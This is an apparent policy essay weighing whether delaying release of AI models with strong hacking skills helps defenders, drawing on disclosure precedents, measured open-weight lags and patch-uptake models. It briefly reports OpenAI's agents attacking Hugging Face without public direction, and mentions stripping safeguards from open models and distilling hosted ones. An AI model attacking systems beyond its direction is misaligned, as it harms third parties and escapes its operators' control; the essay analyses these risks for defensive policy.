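Defenders have made several large repairs without waiting for an attack. In early 2008 the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a serious flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a website's name into the numerical address that computers use to reach it. When a server looks up a name, it checks that the reply carries the right identifying number, one of 65,536 possibilities. Kaminsky found a practical way for an attacker to keep sending forged replies until one matched. The server would then send its users to the attacker's site.

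Kaminsky told a small group of experts about the flaw, and they met at Microsoft at the end of March and agreed to work on a repair in secret. On 8 July Microsoft, Cisco and other suppliers released their patches together. The patched servers sent each query from a randomly chosen port. An attacker now had to guess the port number as well, which made a successful forgery thousands of times less likely.

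The suppliers wrote these patches without a public attack or even a public description of the flaw. Kaminsky had asked other researchers not to discuss the details for a month, but they leaked after 13 days, and working exploits soon followed. Many servers were clearly still exposed when attackers learned the method. Among people who used Kaminsky's online test, the share with vulnerable servers fell from about 86% in the first days to 52% in late July, though these people had chosen to take the test and don't represent the whole internet. Secrecy helped the suppliers write the patches, but publicity about the danger probably persuaded some operators to install them sooner.

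Software repairs before the year 2000 had a fixed deadline, because many programs stored only the last two digits of a year and would have confused 2000 with 1900. In 1999 the US Commerce Department estimated that US repairs would cost about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001. Few serious failures followed. Sceptics argue that some of the money may have been wasted, because countries such as Italy did much less and also had little trouble.

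Thousands of organisations paid to fix the Year 2000 bug before it could cause harm. They could test for the problem themselves. A bank, for example, could set a test computer's clock forward and see which programs failed. Nobody outside an AI company can run such a test on a secret model. The developer could help others prepare by offering a test that reproduces the threat safely, such as a simulated attack on a copy of an organisation's systems.

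Cryptographers are replacing encryption that a powerful enough quantum computer could break, although no such computer exists yet. The work is urgent because an eavesdropper can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once a powerful enough quantum computer exists. The American standards agency NIST began looking for replacements in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. Cloudflare reported that by late October 2025 slightly more than half of the web traffic that people sent to its network used post-quantum encryption. Browser makers and Cloudflare had switched it on for most of those people without their having to do anything.

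Other parts of this change are much slower. Cloudflare's figure covers the connection between a visitor and Cloudflare's network, and protection was far less common on the connection from there to a website's own servers. The figure also covers only the secrecy of messages. Websites prove their identity with digital signatures, and in 2025 they still relied on the older kind. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has set 2035 as the target for organisations to complete the whole migration, 19 years after NIST began. Defenders can prepare for a capability that nobody has yet, but this example gives no reason to expect them to finish within a few months.

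These three cases show that defences can mature before wide release, but not that early preparation is normal. All three are successes, and many other warnings have been neglected. In each case specialists agreed on the danger and could describe a remedy, whereas an AI developer that announces a vague risk gives people no agreed danger to prepare for and no remedy to apply.

### More defenders, and lessons from incidents

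Howard also argues that a large and varied group will notice threats that a few chosen partners miss. Commey includes this effect in his model. He says additional maintainers cover programs, languages and countries that more copies of one defensive procedure would not reach.

Narayanan and Kapoor give fuzzers as a precedent. These tools feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail. They have long found flaws on a scale that no person could match, and anybody can download them. Defenders adopted them widely, helped by having deeper access than outsiders to the systems they were testing. The comparison has limits, since Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI brings real improvements on these tools, and an attacker who crashes a program with a fuzzer must still work out an exploit.

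Having more people search for flaws helps only if somebody fixes what they find. Maintainers couldn't keep up with the reports from Glasswing, even though Anthropic restricted who could use the model. Wide release would bring more volunteers who write patches, but also more people who only send reports, and nobody has measured the proportion of each. A developer could reach many of the useful volunteers by giving access to thousands of verified defenders instead of a few hundred organisations. Governments could also pay people to find and report flaws in the systems of schools and hospitals, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend with or without AI.

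In Commey's model, the benefit of openness depends on what the AI model is good at. With his baseline rates and a one-year horizon, immediate release raises the expected capability of defenders more than that of sophisticated adversaries if the AI model is at least 78% as useful to defenders as to those adversaries. Below that level, the adversaries gain more. The comparison leaves out casual abusers.

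Institutions often change after something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall in which automated trading probably played a part. The crash led to new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers, which halt a market when prices move too fast. Similarly, the AI incidents of the summer of 2026 helped revive the US government's interest in DNA screening.

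However, incidents can happen without a wide release. OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face without direction from any member of the public, and politicians still responded. Governments can also look for failures deliberately. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, so that officials can find gaps in their defences. A staged failure attracts less attention than a real one, but for an engineered pandemic it may be the only acceptable way to learn, because the first real incident could kill millions.

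Wide release wouldn't remove the political causes of inaction either. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies without waiting for any of these. A legislature that can't agree on a budget for hospital security before a release may have the same difficulty afterwards, when it would also have less time.

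### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) found in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that both sides of the GPT-2 debate had borrowed their reasoning from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the term for warning a software vendor about a flaw before telling the public. One of the students who replicated GPT-2 objected that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI was delaying for several months.

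Shevlane and Dafoe ask what attackers and defenders would have known without a discovery's publication, and what each can do with the new knowledge. The attackers who gain most are skilled enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. Who they are depends on what researchers publish. A scientific idea mainly helps experts who were close to finding it, working code helps people with less skill, and model weights help those who can't afford to train a model.

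Defenders gain if publication tells them something new and brings more people to work on the problem. They also need an effective remedy that can spread at a reasonable cost. Software flaws often meet these conditions, but voice cloning, one of Shevlane and Dafoe's examples of AI misuse, mostly doesn't.

| Question | A flaw in widely used software | AI that imitates voices |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it without the publication? | Often, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some rich or expert groups would, but many criminals would not |
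| Is there an effective remedy? | Usually, and a patch removes the flaw completely | Only in part, because people rely on voices to recognise each other |
| Can the remedy spread cheaply? | Often, through automatic updates | Not easily, because many people and organisations have to change their habits |

Publication can do even less for defenders in other fields. Publishing the design of a centrifuge for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system of locks by hand in each building.

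Shevlane and Dafoe thought much AI misuse resembled these cases because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. Researchers could warn the public to trust voices less, but constant suspicion is a burden and can lead people to reject true information.

Shevlane and Dafoe were also cautious about relying on detectors. Grover's developers found that when they discarded the articles their detector recognised, the rest were harder to detect unless they retrained the detector on many of them. An attacker with a copy of the detector could filter articles in the same way, so Shevlane and Dafoe saw a reason not to give it to everyone. A detector of cloned voices might have to monitor private calls, and it would sometimes flag genuine speakers.

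They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of open science, so they did not conclude that researchers should keep such work secret.

The warning about the software analogy needs some revision now that AI models find software flaws themselves. A patch is a good remedy for such a flaw, whether a person or a model found it. But while disclosing a flaw tells the vendor exactly what to repair, releasing a model that finds flaws helps attackers look for unknown ones in thousands of programs, and no single patch protects against that. The 2010 study of vendors therefore supports telling them about flaws more strongly than it supports giving everybody the model.

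Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same research. They say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, since otherwise each group can justify its own release by predicting another's. This is a good reply to a laboratory that expects a rival to release a similar model next year, but a much weaker one once the rival has done so.

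### Practice on weaker models

Iterative deployment is a compromise between holding a dangerous model back and exposing society to it all at once. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition lets people work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". The approach doesn't require wide release at every step, and OpenAI says it may limit some future models to trusted users or release tools developed by an AI instead of the AI itself.

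Practice on a weak model is useful if the lesson still applies to a stronger one, as it does for a bank's new identity checks but often doesn't for a detector. People also don't always learn from experience. Participants in the listening tests described earlier were no better at recognising fake voices in 2026 than in 2021, although cloning tools had spread widely in the meantime.

People also need enough time to learn from one model before the next arrives. Suppose a bank takes 18 months to redesign its identity checks, and a much better voice model appears every four months. By the time the bank finishes, four new models will have come out. The bank is safe if its new checks don't depend on how good the voice clones are. Otherwise, it will have prepared for clones that were much less convincing than the ones it now faces.

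The approach works worst when capabilities jump from one model to the next. OpenAI says it once expected AI to become world-changing at a single moment, but now sees a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is less smooth than that, experience with one model is a poor guide to the dangers of the next. Mozilla's results with Mythos Preview suggest that a company judging the threat by the previous Claude model would have badly underestimated it.

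Forecasters disagree about how large future jumps will be. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, leading to a profound jump in capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor reject that scenario and expect AI's effects on society to unfold over decades. But they agree that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology, so slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse. Howard's 2023 claim that "We have time" relied on a forecast that put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 below 1%.

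A developer can compare the new model with those already in use instead of settling this dispute before each release. Readers rated the full GPT-2 model's text barely above that of the version already public, so experience with the smaller model was a reasonable guide to the larger one. If the new model is much better at something dangerous, the developer can't rely on such experience, and the argument for practising on weaker models then supports adding an intermediate step.

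People also draw different lessons from GPT-2. Altman now calls OpenAI's fear of releasing it "a misplaced worry", but credits the episode with leading the company to iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company in March 2025 of rewriting this history. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the company's account of safety leaned towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

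OpenAI seems to have changed the disputed passage. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes it as describing OpenAI's earlier attitude as "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power", while OpenAI's page now has "outsized caution". Brundage's objection is reasonable under either wording, because OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and studied the results, which is how iterative deployment is meant to work.

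### Which defences have to wait

Software vendors can write patches before a model's wide release if they receive private reports of flaws, and a set publication date gives them a reason to hurry. Users then need a public warning so that they install the patches. Investigators also need a capable model that will process evidence of an attack. They should have access to it before an attack, either as an open model on their own machines or through an approved account.

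The claim that defences mature only after wide release is about half right for detectors of synthetic media. Detector makers can use samples to prepare before the release, but people who want to evade detection will start adapting once they have the generator.

Changes to procedures, such as a bank's identity checks, depend on a credible warning and somebody with the authority to set a deadline. Where neither exists, it may well take a public wave of fraud to bring about the change.

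The argument that defences need wide release to mature is weakest for biological threats. DNA screening, vaccines and mask stockpiles don't depend on a model's release. Publishing a model that helps people make pathogens would give defenders little they couldn't get from a private briefing, and a single successful attack could do enormous harm.

The argument that defences mature only after wide release is strongest for misuse that nobody has foreseen. Testers look for the dangers they can imagine, and a large public will try things the testers didn't think of. A developer can't replace the experience of public use with samples or warnings, because it doesn't yet know what to warn about. But it can get much of that experience from a hosted release, which it can still withdraw.

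## How long a delay can last and what should end it

A delay gives defenders a head start only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Researchers have measured how long this takes by one route, the release of a comparable open-weight model. Most of their results for 2026 fall between three and seven months.

### How soon open-weight models catch up

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by testing an open-weight model, finding the earliest closed model with similar results and counting the months between the two release dates. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with an index that combines many tests. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported an average lag of three months. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points on its index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

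The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the cyber skills of two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched a model five months older. AISI also ran both models through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats the simulation result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

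| Source and date | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Average of the leading models | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average of the leading models since January | General | 4 months |
| AISI, internal tests | Models released from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
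| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |

CAISI is the US government's centre for testing AI models, and the lags attributed to it in the table are based on the release dates of the closed models it judged similar. The newest figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is longer than most of AISI's range, but Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so the difference doesn't show that the gap has widened.

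Estimates of how far open models lag can depend on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on. It estimates that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also says private tests might exaggerate the gap, because the companies hosting open models sometimes run them badly.

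All these figures describe how old a closed model was when an open one matched it. They don't predict when an open model will match today's best closed model. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) finds that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, matching a closed model only 3.4 months older, when the best closed model already scored 60. AISI similarly warns that its result can't show when open models will repeat the unusually large jump in cyber skills that Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. If Epoch AI counted back from the launch of GLM-5.3 in August, that model had reached the closed frontier of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. A large jump may therefore give defenders more time than the average lag.

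Another closed model can arrive much sooner. Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days later. A hosted rival is only a partial substitute, because its developer can still refuse requests and close accounts. But if those safeguards are weak, the first developer's delay may protect people for only a few weeks.

### Why an attacker's wait may differ

A lag between release dates applies to everyone at once, but an individual attacker may get a similar model earlier through theft, resold access or distillation, which means training a model on a hosted one's answers. Commey adds up the rates of these routes to get an attacker's overall rate. Suppose an attacker would need 24 months on average to steal a model, 24 months to copy one by distillation and 12 months to get one from a foreign developer. The yearly rates are 0.5, 0.5 and 1, which add up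 to 2, so the attacker waits six months on average for the first route to succeed. The sum assumes that the routes are independent and that each route's chance of success stays constant over time.

Distillation may already have shortened the measured lags. *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 may be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Nobody has proved this, and GLM-5.2's developer, Z.ai, didn't respond to Axios. If the claim is true, withholding a model even from hosted use would slow competitors as well as attackers, because competitors would have none of the model's answers to train on. The lag after such a delay could then be longer than the table suggests.

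A model's hardware requirements can further delay its use by some people after release. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) connected as one system. A criminal with a gaming computer can't run it, but a state agency can, and a well-funded gang might rent the chips. By contrast, the larger version of gpt-oss runs on a single chip with 80 GB of memory.

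Hardware requirements delay most attackers only temporarily. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched frontier performance within a year. Hosted access to open models is also cheap. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, the model use for its simulated network attack would cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

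An attacker who can run a similar model still has to choose a target, get in and avoid detection. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who fight back, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-defended company. But Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities openly, points out in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't.

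A developer should therefore estimate separately how long each kind of attacker would have to wait. Four months might be far too long an estimate for a state that can steal weights, and too short for a lone criminal who needs a model that runs on a laptop. Toner writes that some supporters of nonproliferation really want to delay open releases by a year or two. No single developer can produce a delay that long if competitors publish comparable weights after four to seven months.

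### What waiting costs, and who pays

People who would have used the model lose its benefits while they wait, and the developer loses sales. Nobody has measured either loss for a particular delay, so Landolt and colleagues had to assume how large the losses would be.

Commey's invented baseline illustrates how large these losses could be relative to the misuse a delay prevents. On his welfare scale, society gets benefits of 0.17 in a year of defender-first access, instead of 0.34 from open weights with safeguards. The delay itself reduces welfare by another 0.10, for a total loss of 0.27. It prevents about 0.21 of misuse by casual abusers. On these numbers, the delay is worthwhile only if the chosen defenders' head start and the postponement of irreversible losses together make up the remaining 0.06.

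Defenders without early access may have to use a weaker model or pay more for one that refuses some of their requests. On tasks that both models could complete every time, AISI found that the closed model Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open model GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. A security team that had to use Opus 4.6 for 1,000 such tasks would therefore pay about $9,000 more. This is one of the few costs anyone has estimated, but the estimate uses advertised prices and leaves out the hardware and staff a team needs to run an open model itself.

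A delay also gives the developer and its chosen partners power over everyone else. The developer decides which hospitals, companies and countries receive protection first, and can exclude some through its prices or eligibility rules. Commey lists other dangers of controlled access, including surveillance of users, political interference and sudden withdrawal of the service. Nobody has quantified these dangers. A partner that sells security services may profit from having a tool its competitors lack, which would give it a reason to want the delay to continue.

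Developers may choose a delay that is too long or too short. Landolt and colleagues note that a laboratory weighs defenders' welfare against its own cost of delay, so the head start it chooses may not be the best one for society. A company that earns nothing during a delay has a reason to end it early, while one that sells restricted access has a reason to prolong it, as Commey argues. He adds that if others will bear the harm from misuse, a company may publish a model's weights too readily, for example to make a competitor's product less valuable.

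Announcing a delay may also lead people to relax. Toner warns readers not to conclude that there is plenty of time, and says that each threat will need several large, urgent projects. If nobody starts them, the delay has all of these drawbacks and only postpones the harm.

### How a deadline motivates defenders

Software researchers have long faced a similar choice about when to publish a flaw. In the 2008 model by Arora, Telang and Xu, a coordinator does best by keeping a flaw secret for a limited time, rather than publishing it immediately or never. The deadline should be long enough for the vendor to write the patch, but short enough to make the vendor hurry. Landolt and colleagues, who summarise the model, say the industry norm that followed is 90 days, with a possible 30-day extension.

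An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a vendor that takes *t* days to patch a flaw spends 3,600/*t* on the work, because faster work costs more. Each day without a patch costs the vendor 0.25 while the flaw is secret, and 4 once it is public and customers complain. The vendor chooses the *t* that makes its total cost lowest.

| Day the coordinator publishes the flaw | Day the vendor releases the patch | Days customers face a public flaw without a patch |
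|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 |
| 90 | 90 | 0 |
| 200 | 120 | 0 |
| Never | 120 | 0 |

If the coordinator never publishes, the vendor takes 120 days to release a patch, because it bears little of its customers' risk. A 90-day deadline gets the patch out a month earlier. A 20-day deadline is too short, since the vendor would rather accept ten days of complaints than pay for such a rushed patch. A 200-day deadline makes no difference. The best date for customers is day 30, but a coordinator that doesn't know the vendor's costs can't calculate this and may sensibly allow more time.

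A software vendor has less reason to pay for fast repairs if it expects an AI model to stay private until the repairs are done. A release date puts some pressure on each vendor, but less than a deadline for disclosing a flaw does. When a flaw is published, customers can see which vendor is late. A model's release puts thousands of products at risk at once, so each vendor can hope that attackers will choose another. A developer could restore some of the pressure by publishing which of its partners have met their targets.

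Deadlines for software flaws also rely on conditions that AI is changing. Landolt and colleagues list three:

- attackers don't yet know about the flaw;
- the vendor can patch it before anyone else finds it;
- attackers need longer to turn the patch into an exploit than users need to install it.

AI agents can now find the same flaws independently, and the time from patch to exploit has fallen from days or weeks to hours. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes in Firefox's code but had not yet sent them to users. Attackers could therefore use an already public model to turn a repair made during a delay into an exploit against people who haven't installed it. A deadline that speeds up patches but not installation may expose some users sooner.

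### An illustrative schedule

Suppose defenders report a group of flaws on day 0, and maintainers release all the fixes on day 60. Installation then follows an exponential curve, in which the remaining users are equally likely to install the fix on any day. The average wait is 63 days, the industry figure that Landolt and colleagues used for the time to fix a flaw. The share of systems with the fix on day *t*, after day 60, is

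$$U(t) = 1 - e^{-(t-60)/63}$$

Uptake reaches 80% when *t* = 60 + 63 × ln 5, or about day 161. This is a little over five months, which is longer than Epoch AI's average lag of four months and within AISI's range of four to seven months.

If somebody has to validate the reports before maintainers will look at them, as in the backlog at Project Glasswing, every later step is delayed. The second column of percentages assumes that validation takes 60 days.

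| Days since the flaws were found | Uptake without validation | Uptake with 60 days of validation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0% | 0% |
| 90 | 38% | 0% |
| 122 (four months) | 63% | 3% |
| 161 | 80% | 48% |
| 213 (seven months) | 91% | 77% |
| 221 | 92% | 80% |

With validation, uptake of the fixes doesn't reach 80% until day 221, a longer wait than any lag AISI measured for current open models. If a comparable open model appeared after four months, almost nobody would have the fixes yet.

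Halving the average time users take to install patches brings 80% uptake forward from day 161 to day 111, while halving the time it takes to write the patches brings it forward only to day 131. A developer that can pay for only one improvement should probably help users install patches faster, unless validation is the bottleneck, in which case removing that bottleneck saves 60 days.

The result also depends on the shape of the curve. Landolt and colleagues assumed a steady rate of installation, with every computer patched after 63 days, which would give 80% uptake on about day 110. The exponential curve is more realistic because it leaves some users far behind, but nobody has measured which shape best fits these flaws. Both calculations rest on the optimistic assumption that maintainers fix every flaw. Maintainers had released fixes for only 12% of Anthropic's reports by November 2026, so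 the assumption fits a well-staffed company better than volunteers. The calculation also doesn't apply to other fields, since retraining a deepfake detector may take less time and legislation on DNA screening takes years.

### A date, milestones or both

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced that it would withhold the weights of GLM-5.3 for a fixed period of two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access in controlled environments. Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them high or critical in severity. The company writes on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that cyber skills had developed faster than it expected.

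Two weeks may have been enough for Z.ai to learn more about the model, but it was too short for most users to prepare. Based on the curve above, even if maintainers had released every fix on the first day, only 20% of systems would have had them after 14 days. A fixed date lets everyone plan, and a developer can't easily postpone it without explaining why. But the delay ends on that date even if people aren't ready.

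Milestones make the release depend on how much of the preparation is done. Commey's milestones include tested patches, protected assets, coverage of the open-source programs that others depend on, and help for organisations that couldn't otherwise release a fix. But a developer that waits for 80% uptake may wait indefinitely, because the slowest participants determine the release date. The people who report progress may also have a stake in that date. A partner that profits from exclusive access can delay its reports, and a developer that is losing sales can declare a milestone met too early.

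A better rule for software is to release the model when defenders reach the milestones or on a latest date, whichever comes first. Suppose the milestone is 80% uptake and the latest date is day 180. In the schedule without validation, the developer releases on day 161. With validation, it releases on day 180, when uptake is 61%. Some people will still be exposed, but attackers will probably have a substitute by then, so waiting longer would protect fewer people. The developer should base the latest date on when it expects the attackers it worries about to get a substitute, not on how long a complete repair would take.

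A developer should not have to publish weights by the latest date. It can release a hosted version first and decide separately about the weights, which it can't recall. If the model could help someone start a pandemic and defences aren't ready by then, the developer should have to publish a new decision with reasons, even if it decides to keep withholding that ability. For ordinary software flaws, one 30-day extension, as in the disclosure norm, would allow time for a difficult repair without making the delay open-ended.

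### What company frameworks require

Landolt and colleagues cite three company frameworks for handling dangerous models: version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 3.3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They say each sets capability thresholds above which the company must add safeguards or withhold the model. The frameworks cover whether to deploy a model but not when to release one that passes but could still help attackers.

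Commey describes Anthropic's policy in similar terms. When a model crosses a threshold, the company has to test it more thoroughly, add safeguards to its use and protect the weights better. Anthropic can do all of this by itself. Neither description includes a requirement that hospitals have installed patches or that banks have changed their identity checks.

These accounts suggest that the three companies do not make society's readiness a formal condition of release. The accounts are brief summaries written for other purposes, so they can't rule out that readiness is a factor somewhere in a company's framework. But Anthropic acted consistently with them in 2026, when it tied the wider release of Mythos-class models to its own safeguards and not to the state of the repairs.

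A company could add such a condition without giving outsiders a veto. For a model above a certain level of cyber skill, for example, its framework could require a written estimate of how many exposed systems have the relevant defence, and a deadline for deciding what to do about the rest. Governments haven't set such a condition either. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework covers cyber-risk reviews of some closed frontier models, but not yet of open ones.

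### What a developer should publish

A developer that says it is delaying a release to allow for preparation should publish its plan at the start and report progress against it, so that outsiders can check the claim. Commey proposes a release memorandum that names the period under consideration, the groups affected, each group's chance of getting a similar model with and without the release, and the events that would reopen the decision. The invented entries below show how such a plan might look for a model that is good at finding software flaws.

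| What to publish | Example |
|---|---|
| Defenders | A browser maker, two suppliers of hospital software and 40 open-source projects |
| Protection expected of each | Released fixes for all confirmed serious flaws by day 60 |
| Uptake | 80% of the browser's active copies, and 80% of hospitals that use the software, by day 161 |
| Latest date | Day 180, with at most one extension of 30 days |
| Events that reopen the decision | An open-weight model matches this one at writing exploits, or fewer than half of the fixes are out on day 60 |

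The developer can do this without revealing unrepaired flaws. It can publish counts, and identify a power company only by its sector if the name would attract attackers. It should also report what uptake was on the first day of the delay, because 80% uptake shows little progress if 75% of systems were already protected. For open-source programs whose users nobody can count, it could test a sample of public servers and say how it chose them.

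Commey lists four events that should trigger a review: new weights from a foreign developer, a large fall in the cost of running a comparable model, evidence that people have removed a model's safeguards, and a failure to put promised protection in place. The right response depends on the event. If a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model, the first developer should probably give many more defenders access immediately, because withholding its own model no longer stops attackers. If users strip the safeguards from an earlier open release, the developer has a reason to withhold the next set of weights for longer. If defenders miss their targets, the developer can extend the delay once or pay for engineers to help them.

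The plan has to say which ability another model must match, because a single score can mislead. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that, in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known flaws, slightly above Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. At exploiting flaws in hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. A developer watching only the first test would have concluded in August that its head start was over, even though attackers still lacked much of the more dangerous skill, exploitation.

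Warnings from competitors are no better as a trigger. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, and independent tests of another open model were less alarming. In July the American and British institutes had tested Kimi K3 on 41 exploitation tasks, and it never achieved the most serious outcome, which was to run code of its choice on the target. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so in 20 tasks on average. A developer could name a test like this in its plan, with the score that would reopen the decision, and ask an outside institute to run it on each new open model.
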